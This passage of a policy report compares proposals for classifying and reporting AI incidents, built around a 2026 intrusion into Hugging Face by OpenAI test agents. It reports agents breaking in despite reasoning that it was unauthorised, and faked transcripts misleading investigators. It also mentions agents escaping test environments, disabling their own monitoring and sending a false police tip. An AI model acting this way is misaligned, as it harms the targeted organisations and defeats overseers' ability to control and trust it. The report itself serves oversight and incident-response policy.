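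The other difficulty was the lack of a human attacker to classify. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that governments would probably have called the Hugging Face intrusion cyber-espionage if a foreign state had carried it out and stolen the same credentials. He said they would probably also have given the attackers a threat group name and eventually brought charges or imposed sanctions.

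Criminal law has a similar problem. Fischer and Presta note that the main US hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test, not to break into Hugging Face. The agents can't be prosecuted because they are software, although they chose to break in and one reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized".

Investigators know more about these agents' reasons than they usually know about a human hacker's, because OpenAI kept records of the agents' reasoning. The American scoring system has no obvious place for this information. On 16 July, an analyst could have entered "unknown" as the actor, or guessed that a capable criminal group was responsible. By 21 July, the analyst would have known the developer, the models and the purpose of the test, but would still have had no suitable actor type to choose.

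## What AI-specific incident categories have been proposed?

The most detailed official category is the "SI control incident", which three US agencies defined in October 2026. It covers cases where an AI agent significantly oversteps its operator's limits without being told to, whether or not it harms anyone. Developers don't have to report these incidents, and the agencies haven't set severity levels for them. Some researchers want mandatory reporting of near misses and of events during testing. Others have built severity scales for AI, but these scales don't require reporting at any level.

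*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found no consensus on what an "AI incident" is as of July 2025, and adopted a working definition that includes near misses. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST, the US standards agency, that federal definitions of a cyber incident don't fit cases where an AI agent has permission to act and then causes harm.

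### What makes something an SI control incident?

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, so the term doesn't imply a superhuman system. Under NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), an agent's action is an SI control incident if it meets three conditions:

- Neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agent to take the action.
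- The action was significant.
- The action compromised a policy, control or security measure that the operator had imposed to limit the task or to ensure human oversight.

The word "uninstructed" excludes most uses of AI as a tool, such as a criminal ordering an agent to rob a company. The agencies also treat an agent as acting on an attacker's instructions if it sends out a client's files because of hidden text on a web page. They take the same view of a model in which someone has planted a backdoor.

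The definition is harder to apply to groups of agents. At Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack while exchanging messages, and a lawyer might argue that some of them had instructed the others. But the definition covers actions by "one or more" agents, so the sensible reading is to judge the group as a whole, and nobody outside the group had told it to attack.

The agencies don't define "significant", so if an agent edits a file its user had put off limits, the company running the agent decides whether the edit was significant. The NSA's press release (2026) adds to the uncertainty. It describes SI control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, while the joint document also counts incidents that affect nobody outside the company. If an agent switched off its own monitoring during a test and did nothing else, the incident could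 therefore qualify under the document but perhaps not under the press release. The document is the better guide for companies, since the press release only summarises it.

The operator's limits can be "explicit or implicit". Anthropic didn't need a written rule against sending practice visa applications to the real State Department website, because the limit was obvious from the task. Including implicit limits is sensible, because nobody can list everything an agent must not do. But the main evidence of an implicit limit will often be the company's own account of what it intended.

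One of the agencies' examples of an escape is an agent exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error. California's law may not cover this case.

The agencies treat SI control incidents and cybersecurity incidents as separate categories that can overlap. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, while in a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its data is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's server causes both. An agent can also cause a control incident by moving machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without authorisation. The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police would probably qualify as a control incident, although it harmed no network.

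The new category probably doesn't cover the hypothetical chatbot whose medical advice led to 40 deaths, because a wrong answer doesn't normally break through an operator's controls. It also doesn't cover a model that helps someone make a pathogen on request. NIST may deal with such cases separately. Its *AI incident response sketching problem space* proposes one line of work on attacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunctions, with a focus on national security and public safety.

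The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that wasn't a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Under most definitions, an agent that escapes from its test environment without doing damage is a near miss, but the agencies count the escape itself as an incident. Their near miss comes earlier, for example when an agent finds a way out but is stopped by a last safeguard.

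### What the three agencies ask of developers

The document contains ten voluntary practices. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for AI test environments.

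Severity may depend on what the agent did and how much it affected systems inside or outside the company. The agencies list severity scores as future work and, for now, tell each organisation to set its own criteria and scoring. Two developers could therefore rate similar incidents differently, which would make their reports hard for the government to compare.

The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information with the public. According to Hoefer, developers can share information about incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. The agencies also want developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause. Developers should then write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before the agents resume work.

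Hoefer suggests that a collection of such reports could show which control failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and which alarming behaviours in tests rarely lead to harm. A count of victims can't show this. Insurers could also use the reports to learn which precautions reduce risk.

None of this works if developers don't notice the incidents. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened in the summer of 2026. The agencies warn developers against relying only on AI systems to monitor their agents. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI for this because their tests produce so much data.

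Candour is also risky for the developer. Hoefer points out that a thorough report describes what failed, which safeguards fell short and what the engineers knew at the time. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want those facts. As long as reporting is voluntary, a company's lawyers have good reason to recommend a short report or no report at all.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims poorly protected. The agencies advise developers to coordinate with those affected and to create a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. But they wrote the practices mainly for the organisations that run agents, not for the ones that agents break into. Because the practices are voluntary, a victim can't use them to demand a prompt warning or a copy of the developer's logs.

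The objection is therefore strongest when the victim can see the damage but only the developer has evidence of what caused it. Hugging Face was in that position for at least four days in July. It might have learned the source sooner if OpenAI had followed the practices perfectly, but it couldn't have forced a less cooperative developer to help.

The practices close one gap in the cyber rules by naming harmless escapes and providing a place to report them. They would be more effective at this if reporting were compulsory.

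### GovAI's seven recommendations

In a September 2026 policy brief for GovAI, a think tank, Zaheed Kara calls on legislators in the US states and the EU to change their existing incident laws.

Two of the recommendations would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, even if the model was never on the market. Developers would still report to the same authorities, such as California's Office of Emergency Services or the EU's AI Office.

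Severity would determine which events get an independent investigation. Kara recommends one for any incident or near miss that is "sufficiently serious". The EU doesn't currently require outside investigations, and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion was voluntary and limited. An investigator with legal powers could have asked why the tests continued after the alert on 27 June.

The other recommendations deal with evidence, honesty and follow-up:

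- More reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
- Rules on which data developers must preserve.
- Trials of "safe harbour" arrangements, which would give developers some legal protection if they report early and candidly.
- A duty on developers to plan how they will fix failures, with checks that they have done so and a way to share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

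Tracing agents would have helped Hugging Face directly. It would also help authorities recognise harm spread across many organisations. If a thousand clinics each reported a few deleted records, an authority that knew the same agent had deleted them all would see one large incident.

If the safe harbour protected every developer that reported quickly, a company could neglect its security and still escape the consequences. China's leniency rule avoids this by also requiring reasonable protective measures. Testing the arrangement on a small scale first, as Kara suggests, would help show whether companies abuse it.

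Legislators would also have to decide how close a near miss must be to require a report. If developers had to report every agent that tried to access something it was blocked from, the thousands of escapes that some researchers suspect would make up only a small part of the reports. A narrower duty could start with agents that reach a system outside the company or disable the controls meant to stop them.

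### An incident regime modelled on nuclear power and aviation

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that each developer state in advance why its model is safe, and then report anything that casts doubt on that statement. This would be an alternative to listing harms in a law.

Before releasing a frontier AI system, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system doesn't pose a national security risk, with evidence for each claim. One claim might be that the system can't help someone with technical skills but no cybersecurity expertise to find and exploit vulnerabilities in a realistic setting. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case.

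Suppose an amateur uses the system to find a serious flaw in a hospital's software and reports it to the hospital, which fixes it the same day. Because nobody is harmed, this is not a cybersecurity incident under China's Measures, and California's law does not require a report. Ortega's regime would require the developer to report it, because it casts doubt on the claim about amateurs.

The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency would then have three main powers:

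1. It could coordinate an emergency response to limit the harm.
2. It could investigate the cause, with extensive access to the system's outputs, some access to its internal workings, and the relevant documents.
3. It could require all relevant developers to improve their security and safety procedures, including developers that had no incident of their own.

Ortega takes these elements from American rules for civil nuclear power, aviation and risky research in the life sciences. He calls these sectors "security-critical" because their worst accidents or attacks could kill thousands of people within months, and argues that frontier AI belongs with them. The power to require changes across the industry resembles the system in aviation, where one agency investigates a crash and another can change the rules for everyone. Ortega finds that the rules in these sectors have clear criteria and cover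 near misses or early signs of harm.

The comparison is limited because a nuclear regulator oversees a known set of plants and can inspect each one, while millions of people can use the same AI model at once for purposes its developer never considered. Evidence against a claim could therefore appear almost anywhere. Ortega recognises part of this problem and suggests that customers and companies building on a model may also need a way to report incidents.

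The regime has no severity scale because it classifies events only by whether they weaken a claim. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Ortega worked, argues that the definition helps avoid both missed threats and needless alarms, and that a more complicated one would take longer to apply while an attacker was still causing harm. That is a reasonable argument for the first day, but after that an agency with 50 reports would need some way to decide which to investigate first.

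Developers could limit their own reporting duties by making vague claims, so the agency would need to insist on specific ones before release. A claim such as "The system can't break into a well-defended network without human help" is easy to test against events, but a developer could dismiss almost any evidence against a claim as vague as "The system's cyber risk is acceptable."

The regime would also have missed much of what happened in 2026, because Ortega, writing in early 2025, limited it to publicly deployed systems. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity at Hugging Face. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write national security cases for internal use too, which looks necessary after the events of 2026.

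### Reporting beyond the largest models

The proposals from GovAI and Ortega focus on companies that develop frontier models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this focus is too narrow. They published the memo on 12 October in response to New York's RAISE Act.

One objection to the law's computing threshold is that it can't account for agents. A smaller model with access to a company's bank account may be able to do more damage than a much larger one that only answers questions. The proposed alternative is to judge risk by how autonomously a system acts, where it operates and which tools it can use.

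Matias and Zhang's other main concern is open-weight models, because the developer can't see what users do with them. They therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including companies that adapt, host or deploy a model. That would help in the earlier example of a company that removes a model's safeguards, since that company may be the only one that knows what went wrong.

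They support this with a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. The models ran locally, so AI companies might not have detected the worm through their monitoring. Matias and Zhang consider this more worrying than OpenAI's test that got out of control.

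The memo focuses on who should report incidents and how, and doesn't offer a severity scale. It notes that no standards exist for initial reports of AI incidents or for later analysis, and argues that transparency will be unreliable without them. New York could also get more reports by making them less burdensome to file, since the law gives some companies a reason not to report. Investigators would need to declare conflicts of interest.

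In their memo, Matias and Zhang warn that models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, have an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. An agent's own account of an incident is therefore weak evidence, as the faked transcripts at OpenAI showed. Whichever proposal is adopted, investigators will need records that an agent can't edit.

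The memo's criteria would be harder to apply than a computing threshold. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it used, but a small accounting firm with a new AI agent may not know that the agent's permissions make it risky, or that the firm has a reporting duty. A law based on the memo would probably need simple categories, such as any agent that can make payments or change medical records.

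### Scales that measure harm from AI

The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* grades the severity of AI incidents from 1, "negligible", to 5, "catastrophic". It distinguishes ten types of harm, including physical harm, property damage, financial loss and harm to human rights. The MIT team based the scale on a taxonomy from Georgetown's CSET and added measurable criteria so that different people would be more likely to give the same score.

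The tracker defines an incident as an event in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts reports from anyone. Reporting is voluntary, and a high score triggers no official response. The tracker can grade harms that the cyber scales leave out, such as the 40 deaths in the chatbot case, which would presumably score high for physical harm. But it can only score events that someone has noticed and described in public.

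Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades a narrower kind of event. "Loss of control" appears in California's SB 53 and in the EU's code of practice, but Apollo found no shared understanding of what it means. Its researchers reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 scenarios and compared them on two measures. Severity combines the number of people affected with the degree of harm. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun. The result is three grades:

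| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, but too little to reach the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent and as severe as possible: human extinction |

Apollo wants lawmakers to say which grade of loss of control they mean. If a legislature used the term for every deviation, companies would report trivial mistakes, and if it used the term only for human extinction, no incident could ever be reported. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) uses a single category instead of grades, defined as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially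 catastrophic consequences.

The three grades are more useful for drafting laws than for handling incidents. The middle grade is so broad that it could include both a cyberattack that costs billions of dollars and a pandemic that kills millions of people. All the intrusions of 2026 would probably be deviations, so an emergency official handling several incidents would need finer distinctions at the bottom of the scale, where nearly all real cases are. Apollo describes the grades as approximate.

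Persistence is still a valuable addition because the American cyber scoring system has no direct input for whether an agent is still running. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) similarly adds two criteria in its approach to incident response. These are observability, which is whether staff can see what the system is doing, and controllability, which is whether they can contain it. The institute warns that without them, a company might fail to grasp how far an incident extends and shut down everything.

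In February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, published a common reporting framework to make incident reports comparable across borders. It has 29 criteria, covering matters such as the harm, the AI system and the economic sector, and seven of them are mandatory for anyone who uses the framework. Governments can choose whether to adopt it, and it places no duty on AI companies.

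The OECD's 2024 definitions distinguish an AI "incident", which has led to harm, from a "hazard", which could plausibly lead to an incident. The framework can therefore record a near miss as a hazard. The harms include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Two categories are more severe than an ordinary incident, a "serious" incident and a "disaster". A disaster disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope. The framework doesn't settle when an incident should trigger an international response. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes looking at each type of risk separately.

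### One harmless intrusion under each scheme

In a hypothetical case, a developer is testing an unreleased model on a programming task. The model gets past a misconfigured gateway and finds a password that another company has left on a public web page. It uses the password to enter that company's server, reads a few technical files and leaves after ten minutes. The files contain no personal data or valuable secrets, the model changes nothing, and the company loses no money.

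| Scheme | Likely result | Would anyone have to report it? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA | SI control incident and a cybersecurity incident; no official severity level | No, but the developer should tell the other company and the government |
| GovAI | At least a near miss | Yes, the developer |
| Ortega | Outside the regime, because the model is unreleased | No |
| Matias and Zhang | No grade until standards exist | Depends on how a law applied their criteria |
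| MIT Risk Repository | Level 1, if anyone submits it | No |
| Apollo Research | Deviation at most | No |
| OECD | Hazard | No |

Ortega's result would change if a publicly available model did the same thing. The developer might claim in its national security case that the model doesn't enter outside systems without instructions. The intrusion would then contradict that claim, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it.

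This intrusion rightly scores low on the MIT and Apollo scales, because both measure harm and it did almost none. The American agencies and GovAI are interested in how the agent got out. An engineer trying to prevent the next escape would learn a lot from this case, but a minister deciding where to send emergency help would not need to consider it.

If the agent also wiped the server and the company lost $20 million, MIT's score would rise and the OECD would classify this as an incident instead of a hazard. Apollo would probably still call it a deviation. Under the American definition, it would still be an SI control incident, and only the severity score would distinguish it from the case where the agent just read for ten minutes. For now, the agent's developer would choose how to calculate that score.

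## Should AI incidents join the cyber scale or have their own?

AI incidents that harm networks or data probably belong in the existing cyber system, with a few extra questions on the reporting form. A short list of other events needs its own rule, because they receive a cyber grade too late or never. The evidence for this is mixed, and nobody has compared the three main options: extending the cyber rules, building a separate scheme, and combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public.

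### Extending the cyber rules

The case for extending the cyber rules is mostly practical. National cyber agencies already have reporting forms, staff on call and teams that can help a victim the same day. A new AI agency would have to build all of this from nothing. The work also overlaps. If an AI agent wipes a hospital's records, the first steps are much the same as after a ransomware attack: isolate the machines, restore the backups and warn anyone else at risk.

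The prospect of having to report cyber incidents may also make companies more careful. Kesari (2023), cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that requiring companies to report cyber incidents to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average.

Some gaps in the cyber rules would be easy to close. CISA could add questions about AI to its form, and legislators could state that an agent's action is unauthorised if its operator didn't permit it. This rule would settle the arguments about valid accounts.

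But of the five hypothetical cases used earlier, only the blackout and the data leak clearly harm a network or data. A rule on near misses would also cover the agent that left its test environment. The cyber scale would still exclude the chatbot deaths and the pathogen unless legislators redefined a cyber incident to include poisonings and epidemics, which network engineers aren't the right people to handle.

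### Building a separate scheme

*Position: Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2025) argues that applying existing reporting methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". It covers attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data, not harm that an AI system causes on its own. It compares AI security reporting with the established process for software flaws, in which a researcher finds a flaw, the maker gets time to fix it, and a public catalogue called CVE lists it.

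They find seven differences between ordinary cybersecurity and AI security. The last column of the table is an inference about whether each difference also applies to harm caused by AI.

| Difference | Problem for reporting attacks on AI | Does it apply when AI causes the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Companies keep models and data confidential, so outsiders can't easily reproduce an attack | Yes, because the developer holds the logs |
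| Known weaknesses | Nearly all models are open to the same kinds of attack, so a catalogue of flaws adds little | Partly, because agents still fail in new ways |
| Frequency | An attack can work through a single query, so there may be very many | Yes, because an agent can go wrong on any task |
| Fixes | Many attacks have no reliable defence | Yes, because a developer can't simply patch a tendency to cheat |
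| Attribution | The fault may lie in the data, the model's weights or the code | Yes |
| Versatility | The same flaw can be trivial in one product and dangerous in another | Yes |
| Overlap with hacking | A thief can copy a model's file, or imitate the model by querying it many times | Yes, because an agent's break-in is both an AI failure and an intrusion |

These differences are a good reason to doubt that a catalogue like CVE would work for AI. They matter less for reports to a regulator, because a hospital can report that its records are gone without reproducing what happened, and can grade the outage without knowing whether a fix exists. The overlap with hacking is, if anything, a reason to keep the two systems close.

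Bieringer and colleagues offer remedies, several of which adapt existing tools, so "doomed" also seems too strong. Reports would focus on the weaknesses that attackers actually exploit. Companies would share harmful inputs in batches so developers could prepare defences together. A company that had found a flaw's root cause could demonstrate it on a public model instead of revealing its own. Each report would identify the model's version, components and intended use. Some questions still need research, including who is responsible for a flaw that came from someone else's data.

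They want an independent body to receive the reports, check claims and publish sensitive information only in aggregate. They expect AI agents to increase the need for specialised reporting, because an agent may combine several models and can reach a harmful state that no particular input explains.

They would also find a scheme that records only harm inadequate, pointing out that none of the 29 fields in the OECD's framework covers an attacker's capabilities or the weakness exploited. A separate AI scheme would therefore need at least two kinds of form, one for attacks on AI and one for harm caused by AI, and many incidents would still need a cyber report as well. A shared list of incident types is possible in principle, since China's guide for generative AI takes all ten of its types from a cyber standard.

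### Combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a CSET paper, proposes a system in which organisations would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others. Members of the public, journalists and watchdogs could report harm they had seen or suffered. A single federal framework would set the minimum information required in every report, and an independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents. Dixon and Frase also suggest exploring an equivalent of the flight recorder to capture technical data when an AI system fails.

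Their best evidence for mandatory reporting comes from hospitals. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The gap probably overstates the effect of mandatory reporting, because the voluntary system covered only events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm.

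Their figures on cars have a similar weakness. The US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance between 2016 and 2021. After it made reporting mandatory in 2021, it recorded 522 crashes in under two years. The first figure counts investigated crashes and the second counts reported ones, and the number of such cars on the road was also growing.

Governments have since adopted parts of the proposal, mainly mandatory reporting. By November 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, China, the EU, California and South Korea had reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. New York and Illinois have since followed. China's mandate requires reports of illegal content and has no severity scale. California's SB 53 also created a channel for reports from the public, and China requires AI providers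 to accept complaints from users. US developers can also report voluntarily to NIST, the NSA and CISA.

The United States still appears to have no common federal framework or standard classification for AI incidents, and no independent agency to investigate them. As a result, the existing channels aren't very compatible. Dixon and Frase warned of this problem after finding that states had adopted different versions of the same list of serious hospital events, which made national data hard to assemble.

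The hybrid is still the best of the three options because it can include AI harms that aren't cyber incidents and reports from sources other than developers. But it doesn't settle the harder problem of which incidents are serious enough for the mandatory part.

### Eight criteria and ten real incidents

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, tried to solve a version of it. They wanted to know when an AI incident needs an international response. They drew eight criteria from AI laws and from the incident rules of other fields, including nuclear safety, public health and finance, and arranged them in a flowchart:

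1. Was AI a cause?
2. Is the AI system in scope?
3. Has one of three events happened that call for immediate escalation? These are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the theft of a dangerous model's weights, if nobody has confirmed containment; and a developer's loss of any confirmed ability to correct or stop its system.
4. Is the incident part of a pattern? Officials add up the harm from related incidents within 30 days if they share a technical cause, 60 days if they involve similar uses or users, and 90 days if different models behave the same way.
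5. Has any type of harm reached level 4 or 5 on the MIT severity scale?
6. Does containing the incident require other countries' help?
7. Will irreversible harm in one country affect others?
8. Does a near miss point to a danger that other developers or countries may share?

An incident can end in escalation, in an alert to others, or in no international action, which the team calls "discard".

The researchers chose ten incidents to cover cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation and less familiar cases such as poisoned training data. Nine came from the AI Incident Database, and the tenth, an alleged ricin plot, had no entry there. They applied the flowchart to each incident on paper, asking what evidence would have been available at the time. They then changed some of the facts to see when the result would change.

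| Incident | Result | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate | Severity |
| Grok produced sexualised images of real people, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Spread across borders |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Spread across borders |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI content | Escalate | Combined severity |
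| A linked network planted propaganda for AI models to train on | Escalate | Combined severity |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| An agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Near miss |
| Police in India disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No established AI role |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military exclusion |
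| OpenAI allegedly didn't tell police about violent chats before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI not treated as a cause |

Under the criteria, five incidents were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. These counts don't measure a detection rate, because there was no independent list of right answers and the same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results. Two of the five escalations overlap, because the propaganda network was part of the influence campaign.

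Discarding the ricin plot seems right on the known facts, though it would have triggered immediate escalation if AI help had been confirmed. Discarding the other two cases seems harder to justify. The researchers estimated that the targeting systems would have reached the highest severity level without the exclusion. In the Canadian case, it is unclear whether a developer's failure to pass on a warning should count as an AI incident.

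The account of the test isn't entirely consistent. The team discarded the targeting case because of a military exclusion, but the published second criterion excludes no domain. The criteria may have changed after the test. In one passage, the Grok images meet the severity criterion once their harm is added together. In another, they are at level 3, below the threshold, and qualify because they spread across borders.

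The second account fits the team's conclusion that the severity criterion was "essentially non-functional" for large-scale manipulation and psychological harm. The upper levels of MIT's scale depend on tangible outcomes, so they don't cover distress or emotional dependence. The scale also gave harm to children the same score as harm to adults.

Gomez and colleagues recommend raising severity scores when the victims are vulnerable and replacing legal phrases, such as "an infringement of fundamental rights", with indicators that a developer can measure. They left empirical validation to future exercises. They also found that the time windows were too short for the Russian campaign, whose parts investigators linked only months or years later, and that the flowchart had no way to reopen an expired window.

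### Can a severity threshold work early enough?

A severity threshold measures harm that has already happened, so it works badly when the harm is growing fast. Suppose a faulty agent has affected 1,000 people when staff notice it, and the number doubles every day. It passes 100,000, China's threshold for its lowest reportable tier, on the seventh day. Lowering the threshold to 10,000 would trigger the report only three days earlier, and would also require reports on many small incidents that were never going to grow.

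The International Health Regulations handle such cases better by requiring a country to notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox, however mild the outbreak looks. The third criterion in the flowchart works the same way. Gomez and colleagues would reserve it for events where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the harm.

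For other incidents, they suggest assuming the worst about recovery until there is evidence against it. They call the share of the damage that nobody can undo D, which ranges from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). Officials estimate D separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology and restoring society. They base their first decision on the highest value consistent with the evidence and can lower it later. Stolen model weights would presumably start near 1 for regaining control, since nobody can be sure of finding every copy. A hospital database with a tested backup would start much lower for restoring the technology.

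Even these rules might not have given early warning of the Hugging Face intrusion. When OpenAI's staff first saw the warning signs, the company could still have shut the agents down, so the loss-of-control trigger probably wouldn't have applied. In the test, the case of the agent that attacked a programmer wasn't escalated immediately for the same reason. The near-miss criterion could have produced an alert, at the latest after the monitoring tool's warning two weeks before the break-in, but only if OpenAI had recognised what it was seeing and told someone.

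Harm that builds up slowly needs another rule, because there may be no single event to report. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If the existence of this harm were enough to trigger escalation, the incident would stay escalated forever. Gomez and colleagues suggest following the approach of banks, which expect some fraud every month and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI regulator could similarly act when the rate or severity of harm rises unusually.

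That requires an agreed baseline, which doesn't exist. OpenAI and Anthropic measure overlapping problems with different definitions, so each company in effect decides how much harm is normal. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a summary of the same research, recommends starting with imperfect working definitions and improving them with use.

### What nine other industries found

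*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a paper for the AAAI-26 conference, compares incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It breaks the design of a reporting system into seven choices: its goal, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close an event must come to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report.

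The goal of a reporting system affects most of the other choices about it. A system can help an industry learn from mistakes or hold companies accountable for them, but few do both well, because people are less candid with an agency that can fine them. The usual solution is to run separate systems, in which regulators tend to receive mandatory reports of serious harm and an agency without the power to punish collects voluntary reports.

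Near misses are especially valuable for learning because they are so common. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a law that applies only after deaths or injuries will miss most of the useful evidence.

Aviation has the best-known system for collecting such evidence. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, receives confidential safety reports and removes the names. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. When the rail regulator copied it, with NASA again in charge, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part.

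AI looks more like rail than aviation in this respect. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions, which help to run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, barely exist in the AI industry. Aviation incidents also happen within one industry, whereas the same AI model may cause incidents in a bank, a school and a clinic.

Pesticide incident reporting may be a better comparison, because both the harm and the information about it are scattered. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and several government agencies all report or share data. A similar system for AI incidents would need reports from users and affected organisations as well as developers.

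The lessons have limits. All the cases are American, and the paper doesn't assess whether the benefits of reporting outweigh the costs. It also focuses on safety and rights, so its advice applies better to the chatbot deaths than to attacks on AI systems.

### Four practical objections

The most immediate objection is that companies would have to file the same report several times. In the United States, 22 federal agencies already have at least 45 cyber reporting requirements, some of which overlap. One form with common questions and an extra AI section would reduce the work, especially if the first agency passed it on to the others. Separate reports from a developer and a victim about the same event would still be useful. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim could describe the damage and OpenAI could identify the source, and a shared case number would let officials connect the two reports.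 This would solve the problem within one country, but a developer could still owe reports to three American states and the EU, with different definitions and deadlines, and those governments have not yet agreed to accept a single form.

A second worry is that minor reports would bury the serious ones. Mandatory reporting in other industries mostly covers severe harm and leaves lesser events to voluntary or local systems. AI developers could report stolen model weights and break-ins immediately, and send the rest in regular batches that software can sort. Bieringer and colleagues favour machine-readable reports for this reason. This approach suits routine misbehaviour, but legislators lack reliable counts of near misses, so any line they draw now between urgent and routine ones is partly a guess.

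Companies may also hide near misses, and this objection is the hardest to answer. Legal protection helps. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Clear rules help too. When some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. But a near miss leaves no victim to complain, so a penalty for not reporting it works only if an auditor, a whistleblower or an outside researcher finds out. A company that fears lawsuits may also keep fewer records. Neither safe harbours nor fines convincingly solve that problem unless the law also requires developers to preserve logs and lets someone independent inspect them.

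Finally, it may be unclear whether an AI caused the harm. For a single event, an organization can report first and investigate afterwards. Gomez and colleagues record confidence in AI's role as high, medium or low, and keep doubtful cases open while they look for evidence. In public health, countries can also report an outbreak before they have confirmed its cause. The hospital whose agent disabled its accounts could report within hours and correct the reported cause later.

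This works less well for harm spread over thousands of conversations. If a chatbot user with a history of depression attempts suicide, it may be impossible to know whether they would have done so without the chatbot. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing rates of harm across many users with a baseline. That could show that a pattern of conversation is dangerous, but the company still wouldn't know which individual cases it has to report.
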